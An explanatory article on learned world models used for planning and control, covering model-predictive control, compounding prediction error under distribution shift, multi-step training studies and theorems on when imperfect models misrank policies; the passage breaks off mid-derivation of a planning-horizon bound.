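# Errors in learned world models used for planning and control, and how they grow under distribution shift

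## What is a learned world model, and how is it used to choose actions?

A learned world model is a computer model that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. It learns to do this from data, whereas a conventional simulator uses equations written by an engineer. A controller can use the model to predict the results of possible actions before it carries any of them out. The method developed in artificial-intelligence research on games and robots, and engineers have since applied it to fusion devices, buildings, water treatment plants and power grids. No learned model is exact. The consequences of its errors depend on how a controller uses the predictions and how closely the conditions in use resemble those in the training data.

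### The basic terms

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A house with an electric heater can serve as an example. The *state* is the information about the environment needed to predict what happens next, which here is the indoor temperature. The *action* is the heater's power over the coming hour. The *reward* is a number that scores each hour, such as a penalty for a cold room plus a smaller one for the electricity used. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as a thermostat that turns the heater on below 19 °C. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a comfortable hour ten hours from now counts about 35% as much as a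 comfortable hour now. The discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ is the *return*, and a good policy has a high average return.

The environment follows some true rule $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. A world model is an approximation to that rule. Suppose that a regression on one winter's hourly records from the house yields

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + 0.05\,(T_{\text{out}} - T_t) + 0.5\,u_t,$$

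where $T_t$ is the indoor temperature, $T_{\text{out}}$ the outdoor temperature and $u_t$ the heater power in kilowatts. In this model the house loses a twentieth of the gap between inside and outside every hour, and each kilowatt adds half a degree. At 20 °C inside and 0 °C outside, 2 kW holds the temperature steady. The *one-step error* is the difference between the model's next temperature and the true one, starting from the same temperature and heater setting.

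Warmth stored in the walls affects the next hour's temperature, but no sensor in the house measures it. To account for such unmeasured variables, *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model in two parts. An encoder turns the history of observations and actions, $h_t$, into an internal state $z_t = e_\theta(h_t)$. A predictor then takes $z_t$ and the chosen action and gives probabilities for the next internal state, the next observation, the reward, a safety cost and a marker for events such as the end of an episode. Many models predict only some of these. The internal state is a learned summary, so it can omit something important. For example, two histories may lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a variable that determines whether an action is safe.

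Researchers disagree about what the term "world model" covers. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in model-based reinforcement learning it often means a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, while other fields apply it to general-purpose simulators that support causal reasoning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines it broadly, as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with finite computing resources. The narrow sense is more useful for control because a controller needs specific predictions, such as what the temperature will be if the heater runs at 3 kW.

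### Three uses of a model

One use of a world model is planning while the system runs. A *planner* compares candidate action sequences by the outcomes the model predicts for them, so the system continues to use the model to make decisions. Wang and colleagues note that the sequences the planner searches determine which parts of the model matter most.

A model can also be used to train a policy. A training algorithm generates *rollouts*, multi-step predictions in which each predicted state becomes the input for the next step, and adjusts the policy until it achieves a high return in them. The finished policy can then run without the model, though it may keep biases from the rollouts. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave the best-known demonstration in *World Models*, using a video-game scenario where the player dodges fireballs. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One neural network compressed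 each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, on those predictions alone. In the real game, the controller survived for an average of 1,092 time steps, above the 750 required to solve the task.

The controller had scored lower inside the model, at 918 steps, because Ha and Schmidhuber had deliberately made the model more random than the game. The difference between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality is the *transfer gap*, and here it was favourable. This result came from the best of five randomness settings. At the lowest settings, the controller showed *model exploitation*: it scored well in the model because of the model's errors, but badly in the game.

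The remaining use is to evaluate policies that come from elsewhere. A building manager could run a proposed heating schedule through a model of the building before using it. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of such a test depends on whether the model is sufficiently independent of the policy being tested, and on *coverage*, which is how much of the range of states, actions and conditions met in use is represented in the training data. A model fitted to mild winters gives little evidence about how a schedule would perform in a hard frost. It also matters how the test is run. In an *open-loop* test, the manager feeds a recorded sequence of heater settings through the model and compares the predicted temperatures with the recorded ones. In a *closed-loop* test, the controller reacts to each temperature as the model predicts it, so an error in one hour can change the action in the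 next.

### One cycle of model-predictive control

Most planners discussed here work by *model-predictive control* (MPC): plan a short sequence of actions, carry out its first part, then plan again from the new measurement. Say it is six in the morning, 18 °C inside and 0 °C outside, and the heater can deliver up to 6 kW. The owner wants 20 °C. For each of the next three hours the planner charges a cost equal to the squared gap between the predicted temperature and 20 °C, plus 0.1 for each kilowatt-hour. (Cost is reward with the sign reversed, and over three hours discounting makes little difference.)

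There are too many possible sequences to try them all, so the planner samples. A common procedure is the cross-entropy method, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, set out step by step. The planner draws a pool of random action sequences, typically from a bell-shaped distribution, and computes a rollout and a total cost for each. Three candidates for the house might look like this:

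| Heater power in each hour (kW) | Predicted temperatures (°C) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 17.6, 17.2, 16.9 | 23.7 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 20.1, 22.1, 24.0 | 22.1 |
| 6, 2, 2 | 20.1, 20.1, 20.1 | 1.0 |

The planner keeps the few lowest-cost sequences, called the "elites", and computes their mean and spread. It then samples new sequences from a distribution with that mean and spread, scores them, keeps the new elites, and repeats. The samples gradually concentrate around low-cost plans. In the house, they should converge on roughly 5.8, 2.0 and 1.8 kW, the lowest-cost plan under this model, and the controller runs the heater at 5.8 kW for the first hour.

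The model predicted 20.0 °C for seven o'clock, but someone has opened a window and the thermometer reads 19.3 °C. The controller discards the rest of the plan and repeats the search from 19.3 °C, which gives a first setting of about 3.3 kW instead of 2.0 kW. The planner doesn't have to identify the cause of the error, because the new search starts from the measured temperature instead of the predicted one.

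Maes and colleagues, whose model controls simulated robots and other simulated agents from camera images, draw 300 action sequences per round and keep 30. On the task they search most heavily, they allow up to 30 rounds with a horizon of five model steps, or up to 45,000 single-step predictions for one plan. The method can still miss the best plan when the cost has several separate low points, and it becomes harder to apply as the number of action variables grows. The horizon length is also a compromise. A planner that looks only one hour ahead cannot preheat the house for the evening, but a longer rollout has more *compounding error*, which is error that grows because each step starts from an already wrong state. Replanning more often limits this error more. Maes and colleagues execute all five planned steps, equal to 25 steps of the simulated environment, before they take a new observation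 and replan.

### The main families

The house model predicts a *physical state variable* directly. Models of this family suit equipment that has sensors for its important quantities, and an engineer can check each prediction against a reading in familiar units. These models can be more complex than a simple formula. PILCO, an earlier system that Ha and Schmidhuber describe, fitted a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the recorded motion of a machine and used sampled trajectories to train controllers for tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. Gaussian processes require so much computation that they are hard to extend to long histories of data with many variables, such as video.

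*Latent-state models* handle such data by compressing it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) divides the typical design into four components: an encoder that turns an observation into a compact latent state, a recurrent memory that carries information through time, a dynamics model that predicts the next latent state, and a decoder that can turn latent states back into observations. Dreamer, the best-known series of these models, trains its policies on rollouts of latent states. Nobody can tell by reading the latent numbers which physical facts the encoder kept.

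Other models predict only what planning needs. MuZero, from Google DeepMind, learns an internal transition rule together with rewards, values and likely moves, and searches a tree of possible moves without reconstructing the board or screen. TD-MPC2 applies a related idea to continuous control. It plans a few steps ahead with MPC and adds a learned estimate of the return beyond that horizon. The information such a model retains depends on its rewards. A heating model trained to predict only comfort and the electricity bill might discard information about the temperature of a pipe in the loft, even though that temperature matters a great deal when the pipe could freeze.

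*Video models* such as Genie and Cosmos generate future images, and some versions do so in response to a user's or robot's actions. Their predictions are easy to inspect visually, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that a model can generate realistic footage and still be an unreliable basis for control if it loses track of hidden state or of what an action causes.

*Joint-embedding models* also start from images but predict only in the compressed space and are not trained to reconstruct the image. Their training can collapse, meaning that the encoder maps every image to the same point, which makes prediction easy but gives a planner no useful information. DINO-WM avoids this by using a frozen image encoder that other researchers had already trained. LeWorldModel, or LeWM (Maes and colleagues), trains the encoder and predictor together and minimises $\lVert \hat z_{t+1}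 - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$. The first term is the squared one-step error in the compressed space, and the second pushes the encoded images to spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. LeWM has only 15 million parameters and planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. In simulation it beat DINO-WM at pushing a block and at moving a two-joint arm to a target, but did slightly worse at handling a cube and worse in the simplest test, navigation between two rooms. *LeWAM* (2026) adds a policy that shares the encoder and can either act directly or propose actions to be scored using the learned dynamics.

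These families overlap, and so do the physics simulators, surrogates and digital twins that people confuse them with. A *physics simulator* calculates the next state from equations. For the house, it would need wall areas, insulation values and air flow, and engineers could inspect its assumptions. A learned model's validity depends instead on its data and on how well it generalises from them. When a simulator is slow, engineers often train a *surrogate*, a learned model that stands in for a slower simulator or a real plant. A *digital twin* represents one particular asset and is updated as that asset changes, so a twin of this house would be updated when the owner replaced a window. It may contain a simulator, a learned model or both.

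### From Dyna to the present

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine version, a controller with an added module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. That same year, Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* described Dyna, in which a program alternated between real steps in a maze of 54 squares and hypothetical steps in a model it was learning. With 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, the program generally found the best route by its fourth trip, far sooner than a version without a model. Ha and Schmidhuber revived the 1990 design in 2018, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits them with the first version to work at scale from pixels. Dreamer then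 merged their separately trained vision and memory networks into one, and DayDreamer applied the approach to physical robots. By 2025 and 2026, world models ranged from large pretrained systems for robotics and interactive simulation, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and Nvidia's Cosmos 3, to LeWM (March 2026), which trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours.

### Distribution shift and uncertainty

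*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the true rule linking state and action to next state does not. If the house records go no lower than −5 °C and the temperature drops to −15 °C one night, the walls leak heat by the same physics, but the model has no examples from that range.

In *dynamics shift*, the rule changes. The owner insulates the loft, and 2 kW at 20 °C now warms a house that it used to hold steady. Old records are now misleading, so collecting more of them would not help. Sutton tested two early examples in simulated mazes. When he blocked the short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one, two versions of Dyna found the detour within about 800 steps, while the third gained almost no further reward. When he instead opened a shortcut and kept the old route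 open, only the version with a bonus for retrying long-neglected actions found it. The others kept following the old route, which still worked, so they never collected the data that would have corrected their models. Before the shortcut opened, the version with the bonus collected slightly less reward than it could have because of the bonus.

*Policy-induced shift* comes from the controller's own actions. Suppose a model is trained on records from a thermostat that always kept the house between 18 and 21 °C. To save money, a new planner heats the house to 26 °C overnight, when electricity is cheap. The weather and the building haven't changed, but the model must now predict temperatures that are not in its data. Ha and Schmidhuber gave this as the usual reason why a policy that looks good in a learned model fails in the real environment.

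A gap in the data creates *epistemic uncertainty*, which more data could reduce. Uncertainty about how the house behaves at −15 °C is epistemic, and a few logged nights at that temperature would reduce it. Uncertainty about whether someone will open a window at half past six comes from randomness in the environment, and would remain even after a hundred winters of records.

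## How does a small prediction error grow over many steps?

The compounding error in a rollout depends on how much new error each step adds and how much each step amplifies or shrinks the existing error. Most of the evidence here comes from theorems and simulations, with a few recordings from real robots.

### A bound on rollout error

Write $f(s,a)$ for the true next state and $\hat f(s,a)$ for the model's prediction, leaving randomness aside. The real system passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ The model starts from the same $s_0$, receives the same actions and predicts $\hat s_1, \hat s_2, \dots$ The rollout error after $k$ steps is $e_k = \lVert \hat s_k - s_k \rVert$, the distance between the predicted state and the true one, and $e_0 = 0$. Adding and subtracting $\hat f(s_k,a_k)$ splits the next error into two parts:

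$$\hat s_{k+1} - s_{k+1} = \big[\hat f(\hat s_k,a_k) - \hat f(s_k,a_k)\big] + \big[\hat f(s_k,a_k) - f(s_k,a_k)\big].$$

The first bracket compares the model's predictions from two starting points, the predicted state and the true one. Let $L$ be a number such that one step of the model never leaves two states more than $L$ times as far apart as they were (mathematicians call this a Lipschitz constant). Then the first bracket is at most $L e_k$. The second bracket is the one-step error. If that never exceeds $\varepsilon$,

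$$e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + \varepsilon.$$

So the error is at most $\varepsilon$ after one step, $L\varepsilon + \varepsilon$ after two, and $L^2\varepsilon + L\varepsilon + \varepsilon$ after three. This is a geometric series, and after $H$ steps it adds up to

$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1} \;\text{ for } L \neq 1, \qquad e_H \le \varepsilon H \;\text{ for } L = 1.$$

Small changes in $L$ make an enormous difference. With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound is:

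| Steps | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

After five steps the three cases are hard to tell apart. With $L = 0.9$, old errors shrink by a tenth at every step, and the total can never exceed $\varepsilon/(1-L) = 0.1$. With $L = 1$ the bound grows linearly. With $L = 1.1$ it grows exponentially, and by step 50 it is more than a thousand times the one-step error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the growth rate as roughly $\varepsilon L^H/(L-1)$, which applies when $L > 1$, and credits it to Kavosh Asadi and others (2018).

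The house model introduced earlier multiplies the indoor temperature by 0.95 every hour, so its $L$ is 0.95. If each one-hour prediction were 0.1 °C too warm, a rollout would be 1.4 °C too warm after a day. In the long run its error would approach 2 °C, twenty times the one-step error, even though old errors shrink every hour.

### Two ways to split the error

The derivation above added and subtracted the model's prediction from the true state. One could equally add and subtract the true system's response to the predicted state, $f(\hat s_k, a_k)$:

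$$\hat s_{k+1} - s_{k+1} = \big[\hat f(\hat s_k,a_k) - f(\hat s_k,a_k)\big] + \big[f(\hat s_k,a_k) - f(s_k,a_k)\big].$$

This gives the same recursion with $L$ and $\varepsilon$ redefined. $L$ now measures how strongly the real system, rather than the model, amplifies differences between states, and $\varepsilon$ is the model's one-step error along its predicted path rather than along the path the real system took.

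Suppose the real house loses 4% of the gap between inside and outside temperatures each hour, while the model assumes 5%. It is 20 °C inside and 0 °C outside, with the heater at 2 kW. The model predicts a steady 20 °C, but the real house warms to 20.2 °C after one hour and 20.392 °C after two, so the two-hour prediction is 0.392 °C too low. This error can be calculated from the one-step errors along either the true path or the imagined one. Along the true path, the one-step errors are 0.2 and 0.202, and the model's multiplier is 0.95, which gives $0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.202 = 0.392$. Along the imagined path, both one-step errors are 0.2, and the real house's multiplier is 0.96, which gives $0.96 \times 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.392$.

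Ordinary test data are enough to compute the one-step error along the true path, because each recorded transition includes a state the real system was in, the action taken and the state that followed. Computing the error along the imagined path requires knowing what the real system would have done from states it may never have been in. An engineer can reset a simulator to those states, but usually can't do the same with a fusion device or a water treatment plant. The error along the imagined path may also be the larger of the two, because imagined states can drift away from the training data.

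The measurable version also has limits. The recorded states depend on the actions taken during data collection, and a planner may choose actions that lead to other states, where the measured $\varepsilon$ no longer applies. Engineers can in principle compute $L$ from the model, but for a large neural network they usually have to estimate it at sampled states. They can also design a network to keep $L$ low, for example by capping how much each layer can stretch its input, but if the real system amplifies differences, a model that always shrinks them will have larger one-step errors.

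### Why the real error is often smaller

The bound assumes that every one-step error is as large as possible and that all the errors are in the same direction. Real errors can partly cancel. If the house model were 0.1 °C too warm one hour and 0.1 °C too cool the next, alternating all day, the rollout error would never exceed 0.1 °C, but the bound would still be 1.4 °C.

The bound also applies the worst possible stretching at every step. Consider a system with two variables, where the first becomes 0.9 times itself plus the second, and the second becomes 0.9 times itself. Its $L$ is about 1.53, so the bound on an initial error of 1 grows exponentially, to more than a billion after 50 steps. But an initial error of 1 in the second variable actually peaks at about 3.9 after nine or ten steps and falls below 0.3 by step 50. The long-run behavior of errors in a linear system depends on the *spectral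 radius*, the size of the largest eigenvalue of its matrix, which here is 0.9. Errors eventually die out if the spectral radius is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, studied how errors compound in simulated linear systems with three state variables. They trained neural networks on 100 trajectories to predict one step ahead, then measured rollout errors on another 100. When the system's spectral radius was well below 1, the error rose briefly and then levelled off. As the spectral radius approached 1, accuracy fell quickly. Above 1, the errors diverged too fast to plot sensibly.

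Other properties mattered less. More random noise in the system raised the error but did not make it diverge faster. Increasing the number of variables from 3 to 81 had little effect on the growth rate when Lambert and colleagues rescaled the dynamics so that the larger system didn't also amplify differences more. The most accurate type of model varied between simulated robots. On recordings from a real 27-gram quadcopter, models trained on data with a longer interval between steps predicted more accurately and covered more time with the same number of steps.

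These results show that rollout errors do not always grow exponentially, contrary to a common belief. However, Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control.

### Training for one step or for many

World models are usually trained to minimise the average squared one-step error over recorded transitions, where every input is a true state. During a rollout, only the first input is a true state, and the later ones are the model's own slightly wrong predictions. One-step training therefore reduces $\varepsilon$ but does little to control $L$. Two models can fit the recorded states equally well and still respond very differently to a state close to those.

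In *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015) described feeding a model's predictions back in as inputs as violating the standard machine learning assumption that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Their remedy, Data as Demonstrator, borrows from imitation learning. It uses recorded trajectories to correct the model's predictions when they stray, so the model learns to return to the true path from states that its own errors produce.

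Another remedy is *multi-step training*. The model still predicts one step at a time, but the training procedure runs it for several steps, feeding each prediction back in, and penalises the error at each step. This trains the model for the way the planner will use it, but the optimisation is harder. For a linear model with squared errors, one-step training has an exact formula for the best coefficients, but multi-step training does not, because the prediction after $H$ steps contains the coefficients raised to the power $H$. *Data as Demonstrator*, a companion work, warns that the gradient used in training can also shrink exponentially as the horizon grows. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-step loss function for robust learning of the dynamics*, used a weighted sum of the errors at different horizons and found it especially useful when the data were noisy.

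In *direct multi-step prediction*, the model takes the current state and a whole sequence of actions and predicts the result in one go, without feeding predictions back into itself. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) reported that planning with such a model led to better actions than planning with a one-step model. In *Learning Accurate Long Term Dynamics for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Calandra, Lambert and colleagues replaced the action sequence with the parameters of a controller, which let their model predict the state at any chosen future time. Its long-term predictions were more accurate, but it only works when the controller can be written as a formula, which rules out a planner that tries arbitrary action sequences.

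Direct prediction needs more data because the model has more coefficients to fit. A one-step linear model with one temperature and one heater setting has two coefficients. A direct model that predicts the temperature at each of the next 24 hours from the current temperature and 24 heater settings has 600, unless the engineer builds in the fact that later settings cannot affect earlier temperatures.

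### When multi-step prediction helps

Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Imperfect Models*, made the first quantitative comparison of these options. They studied linear systems of the form

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + B_w w_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + D_v v_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the action, $y_t$ the measurement, and $w_t$ and $v_t$ are Gaussian noise. The spectral radius of $A$ is below 1. The training data are $N$ steps recorded under random actions. Each predictor receives only the latest measurement and the coming actions, and its score is the average squared error over the next $H$ steps.

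The choice between a one-step model and direct prediction depends on whether the measurement reveals the whole state. If it does, both methods approach the best possible predictor as data accumulate, and their excess error falls in proportion to $1/N$. The one-step model has the smaller constant of proportionality, even though its predictions feed back into themselves. In the exact formulas, the term for the actions is $H$ times larger for direct prediction, and the overall gap between the two methods grows with the horizon.

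For a single variable that follows $x_{t+1} = a x_t + w_t$, with noise of variance 1, the formulas for predicting two steps ahead reduce to an excess error of $(1+4a^2)/N$ for the one-step model and $(2+3a^2)/N$ for direct prediction. At $a = 0.5$, direct prediction needs nearly 40% more data to reach the same accuracy, but at $a = 0.9$ it needs less than 5% more. According to the 2025 paper, the advantage of one-step models fades as the spectral radius approaches 1. An extended version, *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), shows that this holds for a single variable, but that in larger systems the gap persists as long as any eigenvalue stays below 1.

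The result reverses if the measurement leaves out part of the state. Both predictors then have an error that more data can't remove, because they treat the latest measurement as the whole state, but the error is smaller for direct prediction. In one example, a system has two variables and the sensor gives a noisy reading of the first. The true spectral radius is 0.9, but the fitted one-step model multiplies each reading by 0.99. After 20 steps, 82% of the starting value remains, so the model predicts that temporary changes fade much more slowly than they do. Direct prediction avoids reusing this distorted coefficient because it fits each future step separately.

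The 2026 version also proves that multi-step training ranks between one-step training and direct prediction in both settings. With full measurements, one-step training is the most efficient and direct prediction is the least. With incomplete measurements, the order reverses, because a wider choice of predictors cannot make the best achievable error worse. A direct predictor can take any linear form, whereas multi-step training is limited to one rule applied repeatedly, and one-step training selects a particular rule of that kind without accounting for the later errors.

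Better predictions did not always give better control when Somalwar and colleagues used each predictor in a model-predictive controller in simulation. With full measurements and a horizon of 20 steps, multi-step training produced better predictions than the direct method as data accumulated, but its controller's performance improved more slowly. In one test with incomplete measurements, only the direct predictor yielded a controller that kept the system stable. They also found the same two rankings of prediction error in a small nonlinear system.

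These theorems cover linear systems in the limit of large datasets, so they don't show which method suits a neural network with limited data. They do give a reason to check first whether the model's input contains enough information to predict the next state. If it doesn't, adding a sensor or some recent history should also help, since the lasting error comes from the missing information.

### The state-affine transition study

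Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, showed that a model with larger one-step errors can be the better one for planning. They started from LeWM, the small joint-embedding model described earlier, and wrote the rollout error in its compressed state space as

$$\delta_t = J_t\,\delta_{t-1} + r_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the one-step error along the true path, so this version of the split can be measured. The matrix $J_t$ describes how the model stretches or shrinks a small error in each direction, and $r_t$ is the remainder that arises because the model is nonlinear. In a network like LeWM's, $J_t$ changes from state to state, so it is hard to predict how an error will grow.

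Zhang and colleagues proved that $J_t$ is the same in every state exactly when the model has the form $F(z,c) = \mathcal{A}(c)\,z + \mathcal{B}(c)$, where $z$ is the compressed state and $c$ the encoded action. In such a model, which they call *state-affine*, the remainder is zero and an error grows by a product of the matrices $\mathcal{A}(c)$, which depends only on the actions. Their model, SALT, builds $\mathcal{A}(c)$ by adding 16 matrices, weighted according to the action, to a shared matrix. Without this weighting, success on an arm-reaching task called Reacher fell from 90.7% to 11.3%, about the level of random actions.

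They trained SALT on five-step rollouts and compared it with their own reproduction of LeWM, using the same encoder design and planner for both. The comparison covered four simulated tasks, with 150 episodes per task for each model:

| Task | LeWM success | SALT success |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room (navigation) | 90.7% | 98.0% |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| PushT (pushing a block) | 87.3% | 88.0% |
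| OGBench-Cube (handling a cube) | 67.3% | 94.0% |
| Average | 82.7% | 92.7% |

SALT's one-step error was 1.48 to 2.19 times as large as LeWM's. On PushT, its rollout error was also larger for the first four steps, but smaller from then on. From the first step to the twentieth, SALT's error grew 6.3-fold and LeWM's grew 12.8-fold. SALT's measured worst-case amplification also rose more slowly, from 2.6 to 11.3, compared with 2.5 to 21.5 for LeWM. The simple bound is loose here too, since raising SALT's first-step factor to the twentieth power gives an amplification of about 250 million, while the measured value was 11.3.

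The gain required both the new structure and the new training. With one-step training, SALT's average success was 84.4%, little better than LeWM's 82.7%. Multi-step training raised SALT to 92.7% but lowered LeWM to 77.8%. Training a model on its own outputs is therefore not enough to reliably improve it.

SALT kept its advantage when Zhang and colleagues made the tasks harder by moving the goals further away and having the planner carry out 10, 15 or 20 model steps between observations. Its success rate was higher than LeWM's in all twelve combinations of task and horizon, by 4 to 25 percentage points. But both models did poorly at the longest horizon. On PushT at 20 steps, SALT succeeded in 20% of episodes and LeWM in 16%.

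The main comparison used only one trained model of each kind, so it does not show how much the results would vary between training runs. The difference it found on PushT is also well within the variation between sets of episodes. A further test with two cubes used three training runs, and SALT succeeded in 54% of episodes, against 36% for LeWM and 33% for random actions. The measurements of amplification in LeWM leave out the effect of earlier frames, which LeWM uses and SALT does not.

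Slower error growth doesn't fully explain SALT's advantage over LeWM. On the cube task, where SALT gained most, the two models had similar rollout errors over much of the horizon. Yet in a separate set of 150 paired episodes, LeWM failed 52 times and SALT 9 times. In 35 of LeWM's failures and 3 of SALT's, the model's estimate of the remaining cost rose more than fivefold when updated with the actual result of a plan that had scored well.

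## How do prediction errors turn into bad decisions?

A prediction error leads to a bad decision when it changes which plan gets the best score. If a model overestimates the return of every plan by the same amount, the planner still picks the right one. But a much smaller error can cause a bad decision if it gives a poor plan the highest score. The evidence comes from calculations, theorems about environments with finitely many states, and experiments, nearly all in simulation.

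### Selection favours overrated plans

Suppose the planner for the house compares five heating plans. The predicted return of each plan is its true return plus the model's error:

| Plan | True return | Model's error | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| B | 9 | +1 | 10 |
| C | 8 | +3 | 11 |
| D | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| E | 6 | −1 | 5 |

The errors average zero, so the model has no general bias. But the planner uses only the last column, and it picks plan C, which has the largest positive error. The owner expects 11 points but gets 8, and plan A would have earned 10.

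Decision analysts call this kind of disappointment the *optimizer's curse*, after a 2006 article by James Smith and Robert Winkler. It grows with the number of candidate plans. If all plans are equally good and their errors are independent and bell-shaped, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-scoring of 10 plans is overrated by 1.5 points on average, the best of 100 by 2.5 and the best of 1,000 by 3.2. The sampling planner described earlier for LeWM scores up to 9,000 action sequences per plan, which would give about 3.8. The real figure would be lower, because similar sequences have similar errors.

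If the plans differ in quality, a high score is partly deserved. Let the true returns and the errors be independent and bell-shaped, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. A plan that scores $x$ points above the average is then overrated by an average of

$$x\,\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

With equal variances, half of the plan's apparent advantage is error. If the plans are nearly equal in quality, almost all of it is.

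Errors also tend to be larger where training data are scarce, which biases the planner toward plans that lead into unfamiliar conditions. Suppose that 90 of 100 equally good plans stay in familiar conditions and have errors of about 0.1 points, while the other 10 lead into unfamiliar ones and have errors of about 3 points. One of those 10 will almost always score highest, because their scores vary more.

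When the model underrates a plan, such as plan A, the resulting loss is harder to notice. Carrying out plan C gives the owner a measurement that contradicts the prediction, but nobody measures what plan A would have done, so the model's error about plan A can persist.

### When a model reverses the order of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of model exploitation. Write $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ under the true transition rule $\mathcal T$, and $J_{\hat{\mathcal T}}(\pi)$ for its average return in the model. The model is exploitable if the available policies include two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

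$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat{\mathcal T}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{\mathcal T}}(\pi).$$

Plans A and C in the table are such a pair. The definition depends only on how the policies are ranked, so a model that overestimates every return by 5 points is not exploitable.

The main theorem applies when the set of available policies contains an *open subset*. A policy here assigns a probability to each action in each state, and an open subset that includes a policy also includes every policy with sufficiently similar probabilities. On such a set, a model is safe from exploitation only if it ranks every pair of policies in the same order as their real returns, including ties, or if all policies have the same return in the model or in reality. Outside that trivial second case, a model that treats some unequal policies as equal also reverses the order of some other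 pair.

The proof compares the gradients of the predicted and real returns. Both returns are smooth functions of the policy's probabilities, and the gradient at each policy is the direction in which the return rises fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises the predicted return and lowers the real one, so the old and new policies have opposite orders under the model and in reality. If the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset, that agreement extends to all policies because the return is a ratio of polynomials, and the two orderings are then identical.

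The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, such as the set of all policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, however small. It also applies to the set of policies that pick one action with, say, 99% probability in every state.

However, the theorem proves only that a reversed pair of policies exists. The two policies may barely differ, and an optimiser may never have to choose between them. Small steps along the model's gradient still improve the real return as long as that gradient is less than 90 degrees from the gradient of the real return. The theorem rules out a guarantee of safety for nearly all imperfect models, but it does not predict how badly a particular controller will perform.

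A building manager who compares three fixed schedules has a finite set of policies, which contains no open subset. Joar Skalse and others studied finite sets in 2022 for the related problem of *reward hacking*, where the reward function is wrong instead of the transition rule. They showed that, apart from a degenerate case, a finite set of policies always has a substitute reward that orders them differently from the true reward without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that transition models have no such guarantee. Its counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the reward in both states, one earns it in a single state and one never earns it, so every possible transition model ranks them in the same order.

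The counterexample is harmless because no model could mislead anyone about those three policies. It is still unknown which tasks and finite sets of policies allow a model to differ from reality without reversing the ranking of any pair. In practice, the manager needs to know whether this model reverses the ranking of any of these schedules, and the theory does not establish this.

### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

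Small reversals may not matter, so the same work defines a weaker condition. A model is *ε-exploitable* if it reverses the order of two policies whose returns differ by more than $\varepsilon$ both in reality and in the model. For a given model error, there is a planning horizon within which no reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ can occur.

Let each reward lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the *total variation* error, the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability of any next-step event, over all states and actions. For a discount factor $\gamma$, the *effective horizon* is $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\gamma = 0.9$ corresponds to 10 steps. The highest possible discounted return is also $h$.

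The derivation starts from the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002 and which limits how far a policy's return can differ between two models. Sam Lobel and Ronald Parr proved the tightest form in 2024. A short argument leads to the same bound. Run one policy in reality and in the model from the same state. At each step, the two distributions over next states overlap by at least $1-\delta$, so one can match up the random outcomes in such a way that both runs move to the same state with at least that probability. After $k$ steps they still coincide with probability at least $(1-\delta)^k$. Once they separate, their rewards can differ by at most 1 per step. The difference in return is therefore at most

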